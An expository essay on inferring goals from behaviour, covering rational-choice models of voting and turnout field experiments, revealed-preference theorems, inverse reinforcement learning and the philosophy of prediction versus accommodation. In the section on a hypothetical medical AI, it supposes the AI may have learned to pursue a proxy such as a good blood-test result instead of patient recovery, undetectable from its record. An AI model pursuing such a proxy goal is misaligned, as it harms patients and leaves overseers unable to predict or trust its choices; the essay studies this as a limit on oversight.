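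A model by Jonathan Bendor and colleagues does without this kind of reasoning. Their simulated voters repeat whatever they did last time if their side won and tend to switch if it lost, and about half of them vote, however large the electorate. But under this rule, people who voted for the loser should almost never vote at the next election, and supporters of the loser who stayed at home should almost always vote, which is not how real voters behave.

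### A duty to vote

Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, took the remaining route and added an objective. In their version, a person votes if

pB + D > C

where D is the satisfaction she gets from voting itself, whatever the result. It might come from doing her duty as a citizen, showing support for a party or affirming her loyalty to the political system.

If her side's victory is worth £1,000 to her, pB is only £0.00006 at McLean's value of p. With a cost of £1, D must be more than £0.99994 for her to vote. In practice, under the formula, she now votes if D is greater than C.

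Donald Green and Ian Shapiro criticised this sort of repair in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). Johnson's *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory* (1996) quotes their complaint that rational choice theorists turn contrary evidence into "data consistent with a newly recast theory". Theorists added D after turnout had contradicted the model, and unless something independent fixes the size of D, the model fits a turnout of 30 per cent as easily as one of 90 per cent. Green and Shapiro wanted theorists to name a rival explanation in advance and say what evidence would favour it.

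Others had made similar objections. Brian Barry granted that people may well vote because they find it satisfying, but thought this left nothing for an economic model to explain. Mueller wrote that unless theorists can explain where the sense of duty comes from and how strong it is, adding it rescues rational egoism only "by destroying its predictive content".

Johnson replies that the bare assumption of rationality implies almost nothing, so every model has to specify what people want. If the model fails, the natural conclusion is that the modeller got their goals or circumstances wrong. He also argues that scientists judge theories by comparison, and that Green and Shapiro offered no theory of their own to replace rational choice. This is a good reason to keep revising the model, but turnout shouldn't count in favour of the revised version, since it prompted the revision. As Dowding points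 out, people have also told interviewers that they vote partly because they feel they ought to. This is an obvious rival explanation, and anyone can accept it without thinking that voters maximise anything.

Ordeshook later defended D in a short retrospective, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006). He recalled that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that voters respond to how competitive an election is, and that the argument over D came afterwards. He also thought that critics applied a double standard. Nobody calls it a tautology to say that people go to restaurants because they are hungry, rather than to reduce world hunger, so he saw no reason to object to a private reason for voting.

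The comparison is fair, but D lacked evidence beyond the voting it was meant to explain. We have evidence of hunger besides the fact that people eat. We can ask someone when she last ate, or give her a sandwich and see whether she still wants to go to the restaurant. Duty would explain voting in the same way if researchers could measure or change it without relying on turnout.

Dowding thinks there is already some evidence of this kind. Suppose it costs £1 to vote on a dry day and £2 in the rain. A woman whose D is £5 will vote in any weather, while one whose D is £1.50 will stay at home if it rains. If D stands for duty, rain should mostly deter people whose sense of duty is weak. Stephen Knack found this pattern when he compared the weather with what people had said about civic duty. Barry recalculated Riker and Ordeshook's data and found that the closeness of an election also seemed to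 matter most to people who felt less obliged to vote. Dowding therefore rejects the claim that the model with D makes no predictions, even if it cannot predict the level of turnout. He agrees that someone should explain why people feel such a duty, but expects the answer to come from psychology and evolution.

These findings depend on what people say about duty, which may not be why they vote. Gerber, Green and Larimer, who later ran an experiment on turnout, warn that praising the virtue of voting may result from being a voter rather than cause people to vote. Someone who has always voted out of habit might go out in the rain to vote and also tell an interviewer that voting is a duty.

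### Do close elections confirm the formula?

The other evidence in the model's favour concerns p. If voters care about the chance of being decisive, turnout should rise when an election is close. Dowding reports a survey by André Blais of 33 studies, 28 of which suggested that it does. A vote is also more likely to be decisive in a smaller electorate, but only 7 of 13 studies found higher turnout there.

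Even the result about closeness does not show that people vote because the inequality holds. As Dowding says, such studies can show that a change in p affects how many people vote, but not why the voters unaffected by that change turn out. Most voters might go to the polls without any calculation, while a few decide based on how close the race looks.

The formula also gives little reason to expect a close election to have a detectable effect on turnout. If an election becomes so close that p rises a hundredfold, to 0.000006, pB is still only 0.6 pence for the woman with £1,000 at stake. She will change her mind only if D had fallen short of C by less than a penny, and few people are likely to be that close to indifferent. If closeness brings many more people to the polls, they must think that far more is at stake, greatly overestimate p, or be responding to something else.

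Voters may be responding to the parties, which spend more money and canvass more in close elections. A man who votes because three people have knocked on his door may have no idea how close the election is. Dowding concludes that any independent effect of closeness is small.

### Letters about the neighbours

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tried to change part of D directly. Green was the same Donald Green who had criticised rational choice theory 14 years earlier. He and his colleagues divided D into the satisfaction that a person gets from doing her duty, which they called intrinsic, and what she gains or avoids because others may find out whether she voted. In their version, she votes if

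pB + β₁D₁ + απ + β₃πD₁ > C

where D₁ is her intrinsic satisfaction and β₁ is the weight on it, π is the chance that others will learn whether she voted, and α is how much she cares about that. The term with β₃ allows publicity to strengthen her sense of duty or to undermine it.

Gerber and colleagues ran the experiment on 180,002 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. They sent nothing to 99,999 households and sent each of the others one of four letters, chosen at random, 11 days before the election. All the letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote, but they differed in how much scrutiny of their voting they warned recipients to expect.

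| Letter | What it added to the appeal to duty | Turnout | Difference from no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.7% | – |
| Duty only | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Researchers | Researchers would check public records to see who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Household | Who in the household had voted before, with an update to follow | 34.5% | 4.9 points |
| Neighbours | The same for the household and its neighbours, with an update to follow | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

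The letters were assigned at random, so the differences in turnout were not due to the kind of people in each group. The letter about the neighbours raised turnout by 6.3 percentage points more than the appeal to duty alone. It didn't make voting easier or anyone's vote more likely to be decisive, so pB and C can hardly account for the increase. But some of the increase may have come from a wish to do what others did rather than from fear of exposure, since the letter also told people how often their neighbours voted.

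Gerber and colleagues could not have been sure that the letters would work, because heavy-handed appeals sometimes backfire. In earlier research, people told not to litter dropped more litter than people told nothing. Their formula could also have fitted a fall in turnout, with a negative β₃, so it did not make a risky prediction. The experiment was valuable because it measured the effect of being watched, and it also produced an estimate of β₃. The letters influenced regular and occasional voters about equally. If regular voters have the stronger sense of duty, this suggests that publicity neither strengthened nor weakened people's sense of duty.

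The result is much better evidence that D reflects social pressure than that it reflects the satisfaction of voting, which Riker and Ordeshook emphasised. A plain reminder of civic duty raised turnout by less than two percentage points. A threat to tell the neighbours who had voted had more than four times the effect. Duty may still matter a lot, because one more reminder may not make anyone feel much more dutiful.

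Like the studies of close elections, the experiment shows only what brought extra voters to the polls. It does not show why 29.7 per cent of people voted without a letter. The election was a quiet primary, and voters do not normally face a threat to publish their voting records. Many people who received the letter about the neighbours rang to demand that the researchers take them off the mailing list.

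### What people will pay to say they voted

Friends and colleagues sometimes ask whether someone voted. *Voting to Tell Others* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much the prospect of being asked is worth to people. In its model, a woman expects others to ask her N times. She can truthfully say she voted if she did, but otherwise she has to admit she didn't or lie, and lying is psychologically unpleasant.

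By their average estimates, telling a stranger that one voted costs $3.90, because people would rather not discuss it at all. Admitting that one didn't vote costs $11.30, and lying about it costs $3.90 plus another $7.60 for the lie. A non-voter therefore loses $11.30 if she is honest and $11.50 if she lies. If she had voted, she would lose only $3.90, so voting makes her $7.40 better off each time someone asks. If the lie cost her only $2, she would lie and lose $5.90, and having voted would save her just $2 each time. People have this motive to vote only if they care how they look to others and also dislike lying.

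To obtain these figures, DellaVigna and colleagues sent surveyors to households in the suburbs of Chicago in 2011. They already knew from public records who had voted in the congressional election of 2010, and chose households in which either every registered voter had voted or none had. The final sample had 13,197 households. The experimenters randomly varied several things:

- Some households received a flyer the day before that announced a survey, some received one that said the survey would be about whether they had voted, and some received no flyer.
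- The survey took five or ten minutes, and the experimenters offered either nothing or $10 for it.
- Some people could shorten a ten-minute survey by eight minutes, or earn an extra $5 in a five-minute one, by saying that they had not voted.

When the flyer mentioned voting, the share of non-voters who opened the door fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. This was roughly as large as the effect of offering $10. Voters were no more likely to answer when they knew the subject, so most of them do not seem to have been seeking a chance to boast. Registered Republicans, whose party had done well in 2010, were an exception.

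With no incentive either way, 46 per cent of non-voters claimed to have voted. Offering them time or money to say that they had not voted cut this by 12 points. Only 2.7 per cent more of the voters denied having voted when given the same offer, a difference that could be due to chance. Boredom with politics might explain why non-voters avoid the survey, but it would not explain why so many lied, or why voters gave up $5 rather than lie.

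People reported that others had asked them about the 2010 election 5.4 times on average. The motive is worth less than the $40 or so that comes from multiplying this by $7.40, because some people don't mind looking like non-voters, and nobody can gain more from having voted than it would cost her to lie. Given the variation between people that DellaVigna and colleagues estimate, the average gain per question is about $3. They put the total value of voting to tell others at around $15, and calculate that turnout would fall from 60 to 58 per cent if nobody asked.

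This is much better evidence for an added objective than turnout alone, because the values of pride, shame and lying come largely from how people behaved on their doorsteps months after the election. It still depends on assumptions about how these values vary between people and whether the fifth question matters as much as the first. DellaVigna and colleagues think $15 is probably too low, because people are likely to care more about what their friends think than about what a surveyor thinks.

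They also tested the idea on turnout. Before the 2010 and 2012 elections, they left flyers telling some households that researchers would come afterwards to ask whether the residents had voted, while other households received only a reminder of the election. Their estimates implied that the announcement should raise turnout by 0.3 percentage points. The actual difference was 1.3 points in 2010 and 0.1 in 2012. Both results are consistent with the prediction, but neither was precise enough to rule out no effect.

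The model still needs another reason why 58 per cent would vote even if nobody asked whether they had. DellaVigna and colleagues combine the satisfaction of voting, its cost and the chance of deciding the election into one number for each person, and choose the average of these numbers so that the model matches the turnout of 60 per cent. Their estimate of how much the numbers vary is $319, with a standard error of $691, so it is very imprecise. The combined number still contains most of Riker and Ordeshook's D. A woman who votes and never mentions it to anyone may be doing her duty, but this evidence cannot distinguish her from one who votes because her parents always did.

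## Whether behaviour can single out one objective

An observer who learned more about the woman who votes and never mentions it might eventually tell whether she votes from duty or habit. But some things may stay hidden however much behaviour he sees. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about these limits. Some show when a person's choices cannot come from maximising any objective of a given kind. Others show, for choices that do fit an objective, how many other objectives would fit equally well.

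### A shopper who fits no objective

On Monday apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and a shopper spends £5 on one kilo of apples and two of pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends £5 on two kilos of apples and one of pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost £4.

Suppose she always picks the affordable basket that scores highest on some objective, and that more fruit always scores higher. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining £1 on a third kilo of apples. She did not, so Monday's basket must score at least as high as that larger one, and therefore higher than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and a third kilo of pears, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's basket must score higher than Monday's, and no objective can satisfy both conditions.

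Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this sort are the only ones an observer can find. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out his theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Afriat's theorem is that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous objective that increases with the amount of each good makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford.

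So two shopping trips can be enough to refute the claim that someone maximises an objective over fixed goods. Andreoni and Miller tested their students this way, with money for oneself and money for the stranger as the two goods. How hard such a test is to pass depends on the prices.

The requirement that more is better is essential. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, an objective that gives every basket the same score would fit any purchases, because every basket would be as good as the best.

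Passing the test reveals less than failing it, because different objectives can lead to the same purchases. One shopper may hate mixing apples with pears, while another finds them interchangeable. At ordinary prices, both will always buy only whichever fruit is cheaper. More generally, Afriat's theorem implies that if any objective of the required kind fits a list of purchases, then so does one on which a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. To tell the two shoppers apart, someone would have to offer them an unusual choice, such as one between a kilo of each fruit and a kilo and a half of apples.

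### When tastes may change with the day

Someone defending the first shopper can say the shopper felt like pears on Monday and apples on Tuesday. Suppose her score was apples^0.2 × pears^0.8 on Monday and apples^0.8 × pears^0.2 on Tuesday. To maximise Monday's score, she would spend a fifth of her money on apples and the rest on pears, which at Monday's prices buys one kilo of apples and two of pears. Maximising Tuesday's score gives Tuesday's basket in the same way.

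The contradiction disappears because it depended on both days' scores coming from one objective. As Hodgson argued, a defender who can appeal to changed circumstances can explain away any other contradiction the same way.

Letting a person's taste for just one good change can be enough to make a model of their choices untestable. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) begin with a model in which the amount a person would pay for each good can change on every occasion, which they note gives it as many free parameters as observations. They then let tastes change for only one good, by adding a bonus for each unit of it. They prove that this model still fits any finite list of purchases, as long as the person buys a different amount of that good each time.

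For the shopper, it is enough to suppose that a kilo of apples was worth £1.50 more to her on Tuesday than on Monday. She then behaves as though apples cost 50p a kilo on Tuesday instead of £2. At 50p, Tuesday's basket costs £2 and Monday's costs £2.50, so she is no longer turning down a cheaper basket.

The bonus has to be more than £1 a kilo, but any amount above that would work. Since some change of taste will always fit, Adams and colleagues calculate the smallest change that does. They applied the method to tobacco in Britain since 1980, where growing awareness of the health risks gave them a separate reason to expect tastes to change. They found that tastes had moved further away from tobacco among more educated people. This is a sensible way to use a model that can fit anything, but it assumes that people were maximising something. If some smokers were just inconsistent, the method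 would record their inconsistency as a change of taste.

### Working backwards to a reward

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they try to make a machine infer what people want. In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists who study decisions over time independently developed very similar mathematics.

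Researchers infer an agent's reward to predict what the agent would do in conditions that nobody has observed. Someone who only wants to copy the agent doesn't need to know its reward. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little record of how Danes buy cars when the tax is low. Economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those estimates to calculate what the drivers would do under a lower one. Two objectives that fit the old behaviour equally well could lead to different predictions for the lower tax.

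Both fields usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, the rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. A reward fits if, in every state, the action the policy picks leads to at least as much discounted future reward as any other action. For example, suppose a mouse in a row of three boxes always heads for the right-hand box and stays there. At each step it can stay put or move to a neighbouring box, and it gets the reward of the box it ends up in. The reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as the reward at the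 step before.

| Reward of left, middle and right box | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Yes. Only the right-hand box is worth anything. |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Yes. The middle box is pleasant, but the right-hand one is better. |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes. Every policy collects the same reward, so this one is as good as any. |
| 0.95, 0, 1 | No. Staying in the left-hand box for ever is worth 9.5, and leaving it for the right-hand box is worth only 9. |

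The mouse's behaviour rules out some rewards but fits infinitely many others. A constant reward fits any agent's policy, just as a constant utility function fits any list of purchases.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also penalised rewards spread over many states. With a suitable penalty, their method would assign all the reward to the mouse's right-hand box. Nothing the mouse did supports this over the reward that makes the middle box pleasant, although it is a natural guess.

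Many later methods assume that the agent makes random mistakes, and makes serious ones less often than minor ones. This rules out the constant reward, because a mouse that valued all three boxes equally would wander at random. But according to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in one environment can never determine the reward completely, however much of it is observed. Suppose the mouse lost some reward whenever it entered a box, and got back slightly more than that amount on the next step, to make up for the delay. These changes would cancel out whatever route it took, so they would not affect its behaviour, and an observer could not tell whether its reward included them.

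The method is still useful. Rawat and Rust report that Google inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. To recommend better routes, Google needs only a reward that ranks them roughly correctly, even if other rewards would do so too.

### Moving the walls

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that part of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they differ only in units. Amin and Singh also set aside the constant reward, which is the same in every state. An agent with that reward would have no preferences and might act exactly like an agent that had them, so no experiment could rule it out.

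The remaining questions, such as whether the mouse likes the middle box, are open only because the observer has watched the mouse in one environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that it passes on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's behaviour shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y when that takes at most four steps and reaching x would take at least eleven.

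If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a simple procedure finds the reward of every square:

1. She puts the squares in pairs and lets the agent choose which square of each pair to stay in. She keeps the winners and repeats this until only the best square is left, then finds the worst square in a similar way.
2. For every other square, she lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that sends it permanently to either the best square or the worst. If it is indifferent when the chance of the best square is 30 per cent, the square it is in is worth 0.3 on a scale from worst to best.

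Each trial in the second step halves the range in which the figure can lie, and she can test all the squares at once. For 100 squares, about two dozen environments are enough to find every reward to within a thousandth of the scale.

The result answers Ng and Russell's problem, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must always act optimally, which requires a perfect understanding of each new environment, and its reward must stay the same across environments. If the reward could change from one environment to the next, like the shopper's taste for apples, we could learn nothing about it from the experiments.

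Amin and Singh acknowledge that an experimenter could not realistically alter an environment at will, so they also simulated one who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the experimenter used a single maze, even the best method they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible was an effective way to find the true ones.

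### A goal and a way of pursuing it

People do not act optimally. They forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds, often erring in the same direction each time. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

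Even an observer who knows an agent's whole policy, and so can predict what she would do in every situation, cannot rule out any reward. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward it receives, which proves the claim.

The obvious description of the woman who passes £4 to a stranger is that she cares about the stranger and is fairly good at getting what she wants. Three other pairs of a goal and a way of choosing actions fit everything she does equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate.

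| Pair | What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, (p_g, R_π) | To do whatever she in fact does. Each such act scores 1 and any other scores 0. | She takes the act with the highest score. |
| Reversed planner, (−p_g, −R_π) | Not to do what she in fact does. Each such act scores −1 and any other scores 0. | She takes the act with the lowest score. |
| Indifferent planner, (p_π, 0) | Nothing. Every act scores 0. | She would do the same things whatever the scores were. |

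Reversing both the goal and the planning in the obvious description gives another description that also fits. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R) and therefore −p(−R) = p(R). If the woman's behaviour fits someone who cares about the stranger and pursues that goal well, it fits equally well someone who wants the stranger to have as little as possible and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that.

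### Why simplicity does not help

These pairs look contrived, so a preference for simple explanations ought to exclude them. Orseau and colleagues suggested such a preference, but they assumed that an agent usually makes the best available move towards its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity still helps when both the goal and the planner are unknown.

The complexity of a planner-reward pair is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the pair fits, adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns that program into a program for the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The program for each degenerate pair is just the policy's program with a few lines added, so it cannot be much longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits.

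This is true even if the obvious description is the shortest summary of the woman's behaviour. A program for the rational planner's pair could then compute what someone who cares about the stranger would do, and award a point for doing it. This program would contain the obvious description but give her a different goal. The reversed twin differs from the obvious description by two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any description people would find reasonable is probably much more complicated than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias and how much to a liking for chocolate, while a degenerate one would only have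 to reproduce the prices. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable description.

The proofs also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair can be written as a single character, but they would first have to know which pair that was. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help much either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that used the indifferent planner in some situations and the rational planner in the rest.

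The argument shows that our confidence that the woman doesn't secretly hate the stranger must rest on something besides her behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. It gives us no reason to believe that she does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They conclude that people must share some assumptions about this, which they call normative assumptions. An obvious candidate is the assumption that other people's minds work roughly like our own.

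The result is a bigger problem for the view that goals are patterns in behaviour than for realism. A realist can say that only one pair matches what goes on in the woman's head, even if her behaviour cannot show which. Dennett accepted that different descriptions can fit equally well, but here those descriptions give the woman opposite goals. A defender of the pattern view would have to say that part of having a goal is usually acting in ways that serve it. That would exclude the reversed planner by definition, as Dennett's intentional stance does.

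### Assuming how people go wrong

In practice, researchers add an assumption about how people err, most commonly that they err at random. Suppose a man who wants to give up smoking lights a cigarette on 19 evenings out of 20. In the usual formula, the odds of one act over another are *e* to the power of the difference in their scores. Odds of 19 to 1 therefore mean that smoking scores ln 19, or about 2.9, higher than not smoking. An observer using this formula would conclude that the man wants to smoke and errs by not smoking on one evening in 20. An observer who allowed for impulsiveness, as Laibson's model does, could conclude that he wants to stop but usually gives in, so the two would disagree about whether hiding his cigarettes would help him.

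In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues review evidence that the inferred reward depends heavily on assumptions about how people behave. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. Hong and colleagues found that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward. Researchers have modelled many individual failings, including short-sightedness and false beliefs, but real people have all of them at once.

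Schwarzer and colleagues propose training a neural network to predict goals from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the goal is already known. Nobody has to specify in advance what sort of mistakes the behaviour will contain. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

The method works only if the behaviour to be interpreted comes from the same source as the examples, and if someone knows the goals in those examples. Knowing the goals is easy when an experimenter can set the task, for instance by telling a person which object to pick up. It is much harder for the woman with £10, because telling her what to aim for would replace the motive the experimenter wanted to discover.

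### A known goal and an unknown belief

One act can fit opposite goals even when the person makes no mistakes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand Bob could have would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win it, judging by the cards. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. She is perfectly rational in both cases. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what the variables stood for could read the code to see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

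Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that uncertainty about beliefs is a problem even when the goal is known. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment is followed by recovery, and how often by healthy blood pressure. Observers know all this too.

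The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. To predict what the AI will choose, the observers need to know what it believes the drug will change. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world the AI might have learned. Both divide patients into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart in advance.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug, model 1 | Recovers with the drug, model 2 |
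|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | On B only | On B only | On B only |
| 2 | Unhealthy | On B only | On neither | On A only |
| 3 | Unhealthy | On A only | On B only | On A only |
| 4 | Healthy | On A or B | On A or B | On A or B |
| 5 | Unhealthy | On neither | On B only | On A only |

Without the drug, the two models make the same predictions for every patient. Both imply a recovery rate of 0.4 on treatment A and 0.6 on B, so the AI prescribes B whichever model it has learned. With the drug, model 1 implies a rate of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, so the AI would still prescribe B. Model 2 implies 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B, so it would switch to A. The models differ only in their predictions for patients whose blood pressure is unhealthy without the drug. Nobody has seen how those patients do when their blood pressure is healthy, so nobody can tell from the AI's past decisions and their results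 which model it has.

Observers can still sometimes rule out a choice. They know how patients with naturally healthy blood pressure do on each treatment, because the drug changes nothing for them. For all other patients, they have to allow for any belief the AI might hold. They can therefore rule out A if B looks better even when the AI expects the worst of B and the best of A for these other patients. In the example, the AI could expect a recovery rate as low as 0.4 on B, since kinds 1 and 4 recover on it, and as high as 0.8 on A, since kind 4 recovers on it and kinds 2, 3 and 5 might. The observers therefore cannot rule out A. They cannot rule out B either, because the AI could expect a rate as low as 0.2 on A and as high as 1 on B.

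Suppose, however, that 90 of every 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that 80 of those 90 recovered on B and 20 on A. B's recovery rate with the drug would then be at least 0.8 and A's at most 0.3, so the AI would certainly not choose A. In general, observers can rule out more choices when the new situation resembles what was common in the old one, or when they have watched the AI in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can never rule out anything if they know only that the causes of blood pressure have changed in some unspecified way.

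Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even when its circumstances stay the same. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a patient if she would have done equally well had she belonged to another group, such as the other sex. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense. The AI's record shows how its patients did, but not how it thinks they would have done had they belonged to another group.

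These results all assume that the AI wants patients to recover. It might instead have learned to pursue something that usually accompanies recovery, such as a good result on a particular blood test. In the original example, the observers could conclude that the AI would not expect A to beat B by more than 0.4. If they know only that at least 90 per cent of patients who recover also count as successes by the AI's standard, that limit rises to 0.64. If they know nothing about how its standard relates to recovery, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

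## When matching the data counts as evidence

Many objectives can fit the same behaviour, so matching the data never proves that a model has the right one, but some matches are much better evidence than others. Suppose the woman passes £8 out of £20, and two economists each have a formula that gives that amount. One published the formula a year earlier, while the other watched her and then tried formulas until one gave £8. Most people would trust the first economist's formula more, which is puzzling because the two formulas could be identical.

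In philosophers' terms, the first economist predicted the gift and the second accommodated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument over whether this difference matters back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists.

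### Data that went into the model

Karl Popper called a change to a theory ad hoc if it is introduced to deal with a particular difficulty and can't be tested in any other way. Explaining turnout by a sense of duty is ad hoc in this sense if it implies only that people vote, but not if it also implies that rain will mostly deter people whose sense of duty is weak. Popper's main complaint was that ad hoc changes don't make a theory any easier to refute. He also thought they were circular, as when turnout is the only evidence for the duty that is supposed to explain it. The charge of circularity is probably mistaken, because a doctor can explain a rash by measles even if the rash is her only evidence of measles.

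The philosopher Ronald Giere went further and argued that data used to build a hypothesis cannot support it at all, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn containing an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. If someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 620 are black, she can conclude that about 62 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. She built this hypothesis to fit the draws, yet the draws support it very well.

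Deborah Mayo has a similar example, in which a teacher works out the average of her students' test scores. Her method would have produced a figure that matched the scores whatever they were, but a false figure would not have matched them. Mayo thinks evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false.

John Worrall's account explains why the urn is different from the £4 gift. The core of a theory often leaves some numbers open, and researchers use data to fill them in. The wave theory of light, for example, leaves open the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. If the light passes through two slits half a millimetre apart and produces bright bands 1.18 millimetres apart on a screen a metre away, the theory implies that the wavelength is 589 millionths of a millimetre. Almost any other spacing would have given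 another wavelength, so the bands provide little or no evidence that light is a wave. They support the figure of 589 only if there is separate evidence for the wave theory. Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory implies that slits half as far apart will produce bands twice as far apart. If they do, that supports the wave theory as well as the figure.

Nobody doubts the core of the urn example, which is that the draws are random and the proportion of black tickets stays the same. The core of the gift example is that the woman cares about the stranger, and this is the point in question. Her passing £4 out of £10 supports a weight of 0.4 on the stranger's money if she does care, but it gives little reason to think that she does.

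Worrall does not think it matters when anyone learned about the data. People had known for centuries that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, but this still counted in favour of Copernicus's theory because it follows directly from the idea that we are watching the planets from a moving planet. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to fit.

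### Does it matter who guessed first?

On the opposing view, support for a theory depends only on its logical relation to the data, not on the theory's history. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the theory more credible. Other philosophers have found it odd that the evidence for a theory should depend on what its inventor knew or intended.

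Howson argued that ordinary probability explains the advantage of prediction without considering when a hypothesis was proposed. Suppose two hypotheses about the woman seem equally likely at first. One is that she gives the smallest amount that other people consider decent, which a separate group of raters has put at £4. The other is that she cares about the stranger by some unknown amount, so that every whole-pound gift from £0 to £10 is equally likely. The £4 gift had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/11 under the second, so after the gift the first is 11 times as likely as the second. Setting the weight to 0.4 afterwards doesn't change this ratio, because the version with that weight started with only one eleventh of the second hypothesis's probability. The calculation is the same whether someone wrote down the hypotheses before or after the gift.

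This seems right when everyone can see the hypotheses and knows how plausible they were, but often we do not know. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended prediction. In his best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results correctly and says that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses before the first one, gets the first 99 right, and has also predicted heads for the last. Both now have the same theory, which matches the same 99 tosses. Yet we would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is about one in 630 billion billion billion, so she must have some method, even if we don't know what it is.

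Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now it hardly matters who predicted them, since anyone can see the pattern and expect it to continue. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that even in Maher's version the order in which theory and evidence arrived has no importance of its own. The order is useful as evidence of how the person arrived at her theory, which we can't inspect.

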